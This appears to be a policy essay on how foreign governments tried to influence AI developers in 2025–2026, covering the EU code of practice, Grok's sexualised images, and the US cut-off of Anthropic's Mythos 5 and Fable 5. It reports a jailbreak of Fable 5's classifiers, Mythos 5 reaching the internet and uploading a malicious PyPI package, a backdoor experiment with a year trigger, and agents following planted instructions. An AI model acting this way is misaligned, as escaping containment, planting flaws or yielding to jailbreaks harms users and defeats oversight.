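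Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It criticised the rest as harmful to innovation and objected most to the copyright chapter, which could restrict its training data.

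Google's framework offers the best evidence that the code changed what signatories do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates the third version to September 2025, two months after the code appeared. That version added harmful manipulation, one of the code's four risks, to the dangers Google tracks. xAI finished its framework on 20 August, three weeks after signing and three months after a deadline it had set itself.

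The timing suggests that the code had an effect but does not prove it. Google had also revised its framework in February 2025, before the code was final. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish such frameworks from January 2026, so a company that wrote one for the EU would soon have needed one in California anyway. Signatories submit much of the material required under the code to the AI Office in confidence, which makes changes hard for outsiders to detect. Anthropic had already signed the code when it withdrew its promise to halt training.

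### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women to undress them and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Governments began trying to stop this within days.

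| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation; X announces wider restrictions |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
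| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block on conditions |

Under its restrictions of 14 January, X stopped Grok's account on the platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. It also blocked users from generating images of real people in underwear or swimwear, but only in places where that was illegal. X could vary the second rule by country because the rule was only a filter. Reuters reporters who tried Grok afterwards still got sexualised images of real people from most of their requests.

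Indonesia and Malaysia could block Grok with little disruption because their people had many other chatbots, but the blocks were easy to evade. X made its changes on the same day that California, its home state, opened an inquiry, and before any investigator had reached a decision. X also had to consider advertisers, app stores and the threat of British fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, so the two Asian governments probably deserve only part of the credit.

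The episode had a more lasting effect on the law. In February Britain brought into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent. In May EU negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that produce such images. The Commission could investigate Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because Grok was part of X, which was large enough to face the Act's strictest duties. At the end of August the Commission extended those duties to ChatGPT, which must meet them by the end of December 2026, according to Adnkronos' *ChatGPT, Reddit e Roblox nel mirino dell'antitrust UE* (2026).

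### Keeping products out of Europe

Developers can answer a demanding government by keeping a product away. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark within days. Delays have been far more common than departures:

- Google launched its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but reached the EU only in July, after Ireland's regulator asked for more information and Google added privacy controls.
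- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features for iPhones in the EU, blaming competition law. Most arrived in April 2025.
- Meta decided in July 2024 not to offer its models that handle images in the EU. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, excluded companies and people based there, although customers could still use products built with it.

When a product is delayed, the firm loses some sales and Europeans lose a few months' use of it, which weakens the political case for strict rules. Delay can also give the host leverage, as it did with Bard, when Google made changes to gain entry. Meta's exclusion did nothing for safety, because anyone in the world could download the model's weights and the licence kept out only those who obeyed it.

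### Tariff threats and visa bans

The US government treated foreign digital rules as attacks on American companies. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries that taxed or regulated those companies unfairly. On 27 June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and two days later Canada dropped the tax. In August he threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports to any country with such taxes or rules. After the Commission fined X €120 million in December under the Digital Services Act, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. They included Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act, and the head of the group that counted Grok's images a month later.

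The Commission still opened its Grok investigation in January 2026. Its timetable for AI is harder to judge because the Commission kept some dates and moved others.

| AI Act rules | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Began on time, six days after the EU and the US announced a trade deal |
| AI Office's power to fine those makers | 2 August 2026 | Kept |
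| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Commission proposed a delay in November 2025; negotiators agreed in May 2026 on December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | Delayed to August 2028 |

American pressure may have contributed to the delays, but it was not the only cause. The technical standards companies needed were late, and more than forty European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The rules that matter most for frontier developers were not delayed. Britain's handling of its AI bill is a clearer case of a host state adjusting to Washington, even though Washington made no tariff threat aimed at the bill.

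### What moved and what stayed put

Host states got the most from firms when a change was easy and the firm could make it without retraining its model. Such changes included privacy notices, opt-outs, image filters, published frameworks, and most of the safeguards that British testers helped strengthen. Several of them also reached users outside the country that requested them. Some governments also influenced training data, but they did so to protect privacy, not to limit what a model could do.

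No government in these cases got a foreign developer to postpone training a model, cancel a release on safety grounds or restrict its staff's use of an unreleased model. For most of the period, few tried. Italy's questions concerned personal data, Indonesia's and Malaysia's concerned images, and the British letter concerned paperwork. The Seoul pledge and the EU code addressed restraint, but the pledge carried no penalty, and the AI Office could not impose fines under the law behind the code until August 2026. Protection of model weights is harder to assess, because developers keep the details secret from governments as well as from potential thieves.

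## Mythos, Fable and the American cut-off, April to September 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model it had finished, on general sale because the model was so good at breaking into software. No foreign government had obtained a decision of this kind from a developer. Governments outside the United States then spent months asking for access. Their main request was that Anthropic share a dangerous model more widely, rather than behave more safely.

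### Why Anthropic limited Mythos

A zero-day is a security flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and finding one used to take rare skill. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD and let an attacker crash any machine running that system. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take over the machine.

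Attackers and defenders can both use a list of software flaws, but defenders need more time to act on it, because they have to write a patch, test it and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Anthropic therefore gave defenders early access to the model through Project Glasswing. Eleven launch partners, all American, received it, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, as did more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by the start of June. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models this capable within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

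People outside the programme also benefited, because a patched browser protects everyone who installs the patch, but they could not use the model to search their own code. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) lists European banks, software companies and governments among those left out. The banks worried most, because they run ageing, interconnected systems. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, was calmer. According to teiss, he told journalists that everyone was trying to get in but that it was right to limit access for now.

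Britain's testing institute, UK AISI, got to examine Mythos, but the European Commission's AI Office did not. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer quotes, thought Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers and as little risk of leaks as possible. UK AISI had a track record and the AI Office was still "an unknown quantity".

### Brussels asks, April to June

Commission officials first met Anthropic about Mythos on 15 April, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. At the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to the model, and the White House told the company it objected. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied any shortage in a statement quoted in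 Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and said it was talking to the government about bringing in more parties.

The European Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May. The company declined, citing short notice, and faced no penalty for doing so. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee that talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access. Others at the hearing were less worried. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Hans de Vries, a former board member of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said companies were already patching their software successfully with weaker models. That month thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to demand access for ENISA.

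On 11 May the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said there had been "four or five meetings" with Anthropic. By then OpenAI had offered the EU its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who handles OpenAI's dealings with governments, led the approach. Regnier praised OpenAI and said the talks with Anthropic were at a different stage. The Commission also noted that the AI Office would gain its enforcement powers on 2 August, and Regnier said it would then ensure it got access if necessary.

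Commission officials went to San Francisco on Thursday 28 May to press their case. Any decision on EU access would probably need the US government's approval, according to one person familiar with the plans quoted in the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, the first EU agency to be given access according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries.

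### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model, Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, to the public. Fable 5's classifiers block requests that look like hacking, along with many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls those extra refusals a safety margin. A weak jailbreak gets past only this margin and gives an attacker little of use, whereas a universal one would give access to everything Mythos 5 can do.

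Amazon's researchers found a way past the classifiers within days. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying it would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report.

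Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. It tells one company privately that it needs a licence for something the published rules do not specifically cover. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
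- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in California.

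Mayer Brown doubts that these provisions reach so far. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, had covered the weights of AI models, but no one had yet treated a model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, because the user never receives the code. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power in June. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. A Fable 5 customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

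When Italy objected to ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI could block users in Italy, because an internet address usually shows which country a user is in. It does not show the user's citizenship. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, announced that the company was switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running, so most customers had a worse service rather than none, and the cut-off was milder than what Washington could have ordered.

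Anthropic obeyed but disputed the decision. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. US officials, UK AISI and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The company argued that holding every developer to the same standard would essentially stop releases of new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

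Anthropic later had eight other models attempt the exploit in Amazon's report, and all of them succeeded, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a stake in these results, but an outsider had reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, found the response "way out of line" with the research, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

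### Evian, 15 to 17 June

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in the French resort of Evian three days after the order. Anthropic and the administration held talks on the opening day without reaching a result, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

At that evening's dinner several delegations raised the matter with Lutnick. In *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, Rose, Rinke and Payne cite diplomats who described a plan to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the advanced models despite the restrictions. A White House official said the president's team had "an open line of communication" with allies. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the plan as a compromise, since Washington did not want to open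 the models to all and could not easily shut out its allies.

President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that he expected progress within weeks. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models, and praised American efforts to make AI firms act responsibly. The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to study what frontier AI might do to financial stability, productivity and jobs.

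The summit did not set up a scheme for access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the leaders' meeting with the heads of the AI companies did not deal with the directive and settled nothing. The diplomats' account of the dinner is compatible with that, because the conversations there were informal.

### The controls come off

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved organisations were American, so the French government could not use the model, although a French engineer at one of them could. On the same day OpenAI said that, at the US government's request, it was giving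 its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public worldwide | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Public worldwide | Approved US organisations; foreign partners waiting |
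| By 10 September | Public worldwide | ENISA testing it, for defensive use only |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company had done and promised. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, at the price of refusing more harmless coding requests. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had tried the safeguards before and after the change. It also made these commitments to the US government:

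- Officials will get early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
- The company will tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams, and supply computing capacity, for joint research.
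- It will work towards a common, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic admits that the list mixes existing practice with new proposals, and it had already been working with American testers for nearly two years. The new classifier is the clearest change. The company also began drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

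The Commerce Department kept its leverage over Anthropic. In Lutnick's letter, seen by Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, the department "reserves the right" to reconsider and to require a licence again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew there were "tools at our disposal" if they did not share their models voluntarily (S&P Global).

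### Allied pressure or a private bargain?

Commerce lifted the controls thirteen days after Macron predicted progress, so the allies may have had some influence. Their commercial argument also had support inside the United States. Cameron Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when the Snowden story broke in 2013, argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that the order undermined the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad. He recalls having to push the White House in the Snowden case to consider the harm to American companies. The Obama administration eventually responded to that harm, and the Trump administration may have responded to similar harm faster.

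The details of the reversal suggest that allies had little influence on it. Commerce's first exception, made four days before it lifted the controls, covered American organisations but no allied government. Officials used the phrase "trusted partners" in June, but it had already appeared in a presidential order of 2 June, which asked developers to offer new models to the government for testing up to 30 days before releasing them to such partners. Its reappearance is therefore not evidence that the dinner at Evian had an effect. In the last week of June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Washington wanted their support for the pact, and they gave it before they had regained access.

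The evidence for a bargain with Anthropic is more direct. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, attributed the withdrawal of the controls to the risks that the two models "now presented". His letter named the company's commitments and made the future of the controls depend on them. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to those commitments before Commerce lifted the restrictions. The public record contains no promise to an ally.

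Both parties had reasons to tell the story this way, so their account calls for some caution. Commerce could present the order as a success, and Anthropic, which had filed confidentially to go public, could show that it was on good terms with its government. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic maintained, the new classifier may also have let officials lift, without losing face, an order that was costing American companies money. Allied complaints would then have been another reason to lift it. I think they probably shortened the shutdown somewhat but did not shape its terms.

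The allies' threat was also weak. They could buy less American AI at some later date, but the loss would fall on companies, not on the officials who had signed the order. Commerce could keep Anthropic's best products off the market until the company satisfied it. Even so, a firm's own government does not automatically get its way. Anthropic had refused that year to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" in response.

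### Was the order sound policy?

Anthropic's statements support the government's case. On 2 June the company wrote that releasing abilities like those of Mythos to everyone would require highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and said the safeguards were ready. An official who then heard that Amazon had bypassed them within three days had good reason to be alarmed and could not quickly tell whether the next bypass would be worse.

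The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they could do. Suspending a safe model for 18 days inconveniences its customers, who could fall back on Anthropic's older models. Leaving an unsafe one running might give a hostile intelligence service a stock of zero-days that nobody could take back. RUSI notes that, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Mayer Brown has doubts about the law but accepts that the public record gave the department a factual basis for finding a risk.

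The order was poorly suited to that danger. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, and most of the foreigners the order shut out were citizens of friendly countries, including the British testers who had just helped to check Fable 5. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted partners, so a way round Fable 5's safeguards gave no new information about Mythos 5. Commerce may have had separate worries about foreign partners, but it did not say so.

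Kessler confirmed to the House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licences, did not have to approve the decision. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy in private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the settlement but warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox.

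If Anthropic reports CAISI's view correctly, the government's testers thought both the original and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That makes the emergency look smaller in hindsight, though officials could not have known this on 12 June. Suspending only Fable 5, with stated reasons and a review date, would have given them the same time to investigate without cutting foreign defenders off from Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

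### ENISA gets in

When the order came, ENISA had been offered access but had not yet received it. On 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Regnier noted that the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. For a parliamentary hearing that month, the committee had asked for Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent a colleague instead. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, concluded that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe".

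OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access to it within about a week. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was also testing Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. That was 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos and about 100 days after it invited ENISA. Anthropic expected its lead to last six to twelve months, so the wait after the invitation took up between a quarter and a half of that lead.

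American objections probably account for most of the delay before June. Quartz (2026) relays reports that Washington had blocked some of Anthropic's earlier attempts to widen the programme, and that the company believed it needed American clearance before giving any foreign government access. American objections explain less of the delay over the summer, because the export controls lasted 18 of those 100 days, although Anthropic was still coordinating with the American government over foreign partners after they ended.

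*Anthropic Invites EU To Access Mythos* (BeauHD, 2026) reports that an EU official told *Politico* the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. The Commission gave that job to ENISA, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU sources*. But the secure testing platform that the Commission and ENISA are building is due only at the end of 2026, so ENISA started without it. ENISA also started on OpenAI's Astra in a week. That comparison makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should, because Astra was already on release and Anthropic has never sold Mythos 5 to the public. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, citing Bloomberg, reports months of argument over the nature and scope of ENISA's access, which seems the most likely cause of the delay after June.

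The timing of Anthropic's invitation is consistent with both rivalry with OpenAI, which had made its own offer three weeks earlier, and the approach of 2 August. RUSI observes that developers hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. ENISA is not a regulator, so Anthropic could hope that admitting it would make a formal demand from the AI Office less likely. The Commission called the result a "constructive collaboration" and has not said whether the pressure produced the agreement. The rival offer, the coming powers and the trip to San Francisco all fell within a few weeks, so their effects cannot be separated.

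ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and does not have the newer Mythos 5.1, which UK AISI had not received either, according to an insider whom Techzine cites. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards are active in the version ENISA is testing, or what would happen if the agency found a serious problem. On 9 September, the day before the Commission's announcement, Europeans learned from Anthropic that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a misconfigured evaluation and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

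## Building alternatives and pooling bargaining power, 2025 to 2026

By September 2026 European governments had two worries about Mythos 5. Washington had shown in June that it could take the model away, and the PyPI upload had shown that Anthropic did not fully control the model. A European rival would ease the worry about supply, but it would not make Anthropic's evaluations more careful.

Governments have put most of their effort into AI supply. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a workshop held five days after the June order, reports that cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents have not been central to debates about AI sovereignty. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes similar priorities at the United Nations, where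 governments were the only group to rank building capacity first in a consultation before the July meeting on AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

| Option | Securing supply | Making a foreign developer safer |
|---|---|---|
| Own models and computing | Helps, though the chips are American | Very little, and may add to a race |
| Open-weight models | Helps at once, at a lower level of ability | Nothing directly |
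| Chips, machines and memory | May deter a cut-off | Could slow a developer but hardly steer it |
| Investment and local data centres | Some priority in access | Possible in principle |
| Joint bargaining | Little help against an order from Washington | The best prospect, if members hold together |

### Europe's package and the gigafactories

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package. The Commission hopes to attract €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories, and €2 billion for open-source software, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026). Most of that €422 billion would have to come from others.

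The best-known part is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft law on data centres and public purchasing. The Commission proposes to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and to grade cloud services by four levels of sovereignty. Governments would have to decide which level each of their services needs. Most services would need only the two lowest levels, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. Nolan reports that about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European standard and that any supplier could compete for the rest. Caffarra called the package "very feeble" and blamed pressure from Washington. In its explanatory text, the Commission notes that the EU's AI Act protects safety but "does not cover aspects of sovereignty", so the EU pursues the two aims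 through separate laws.

The gigafactories are data centres large enough to train frontier models. On 30 July the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, invited bids for up to seven, four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000. All seven together would have at least 600,000 chips and would more than double the EU's AI computing, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026). The plan is for €10 billion of public money to attract €20 billion from private investors. The public share is a promise to buy computing time, which guarantees the builders a customer.

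Funding for the EU's planned AI gigafactories is uncertain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. The rest depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed. No bids had arrived by late October, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), and EuroHPC moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. It then gave bidders for the four smaller sites until 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton have teamed up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026)).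 Since the winners will have up to 18 months to start operating, the first sites will probably open in the second half of 2028.

Even a complete success would leave Europe far behind. The UN's scientific panel, cited by Tanner and colleagues, found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If the EU has half of the remaining 10%, doubling its computing power overnight would raise its share from 5% to about 9.5%, and American and Chinese companies will also keep building.

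The chips would also be American, so an export order could stop new deliveries, although installed chips would keep running. After a cut-off, the gigafactories would therefore be most useful if Europe already had a good model to run on them.

### What "sovereign" products provide

Other governments are making the same bet on a smaller scale. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries outside the United States and China by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Four-fifths of the projects that began in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure such as data centres.

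Most of the model projects that disclose their base adapt a foreign open-weight model, and three-fifths of those bases are American. About 40% of model projects now train from scratch. These models are far behind the frontier but can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model outperformed one of Meta's models at this task.

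American companies sell many of the products that governments buy to reduce their dependence on American companies. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found Nvidia behind AI data centres in 25 countries and counted 18 partnerships under OpenAI's programme for governments. They conclude that such offers often rearrange dependence without ending it. Cloud companies offer three kinds of protection:

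- The American firm runs the service, stores data locally and may let customers hold the encryption keys. This protects data but does not stop the firm from ending the service.
- A local company runs the service on American technology, as the French firm S3NS does with Google's. This makes it harder for American authorities to demand data, but the operator still needs Google's updates.
- The customer runs a disconnected copy on its own premises. It can keep working after a cut-off, although it stops improving. Armies and intelligence agencies are the main users.

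Only the disconnected copy offers much protection against an order like the one in June. Measured by investment, American companies also run 48% of the 775 data centre projects outside the United States examined in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026).

Meinhardt and colleagues still see gains in these products, since some developers get their first access to advanced chips and public records stay in the country. But a government that hosts ChatGPT locally cannot inspect or modify the model, and hosting gives it no say in how OpenAI tests the next one.

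### Could a rival make AI less safe?

Building a competitor might make foreign developers less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave the standard argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. More teams and more hostility between them can both raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill for winning.

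Anthropic dropped its promise to halt training because competitors would carry on, which fits this model. The June shutdown also changed the political debate. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded by criticising Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI, according to Nolan.

The argument applies to few of the 184 projects. A small translation model puts no pressure on OpenAI. The danger would come from a European or Gulf developer that got close to the frontier, and getting that close would also give the developer's government a strong bargaining position. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, suggests that Europe build smaller and more efficient models instead. She questions whether a gap of a few percentage points justifies the cost of an all-out race, and argues that the fear of being left behind serves the companies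 developing the technology.

A publicly funded laboratory could also help with safety, since its engineers would understand frontier models well enough to inspect those built elsewhere and its computers could run tests. Britain gained influence over American safeguards through skilled testers, without owning a frontier model. If safety is the aim, a government would probably get more for its money from a testing institute like UK AISI than from its own frontier developer.

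### Open-weight models as a fallback

A government that had downloaded a capable open-weight model before 12 June could have used it throughout the shutdown. The best of these models are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023.

Running a large model takes preparation. China's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes of fast memory if each takes up four bits. A server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips has about 1.5 terabytes, but the model needs extra memory to run, so each copy takes at least two servers at several hundred thousand dollars apiece. A ministry could afford that, but a small hospital would need someone else to run the model for it.

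Running the model on their own machines keeps users' data from flowing to China, but other risks remain. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by testers. The US government wants to sell American AI, and newer models may do better, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by bias.

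Hidden behaviour is harder to test for. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write sound code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody can yet read a model's weights the way British inspectors could read Huawei's source code, line by line. No one has shown that a Chinese developer planted such a trigger, but a user would struggle to rule it out.

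The open-weight fallback does nothing for the safety of American developers. Anyone who has the weights can also train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If an open-weight model matched the hacking ability of Mythos, everyone hosting it, including criminals, would have a secure supply of that ability. The supply of new versions is also uncertain, because Chinese companies may stop releasing the weights of their best models. Alibaba already kept its largest 2025 model, Qwen3-Max, closed.

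### Machines, chips and memory

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply things that American AI developers cannot do without. The Netherlands supplies ASML's chipmaking machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

| Input | Who could withhold it | When developers would feel it | Main risk to the state |
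|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's machines | Dutch government, through export licences | A year or more | Loss of ASML's main markets and American parts |
| TSMC's chips | Taiwan's economy ministry, through export permits | Months | Loss of American military support |
| Korean memory | South Korea's trade ministry, probably by a new rule | Weeks to months | Strain on the alliance; sales lost to America's Micron |

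In an embargo, memory would probably run short first. Makers of DRAM, which is used to build high-bandwidth memory, held only two to four weeks of stock in October 2025, according to the market researcher TrendForce. Nvidia held about four months of inventory around then, much of it unfinished, so developers would keep receiving some chips for a while. Even once the shortage reached developers, the embargo would only slow their growth, because their installed chips would keep working.

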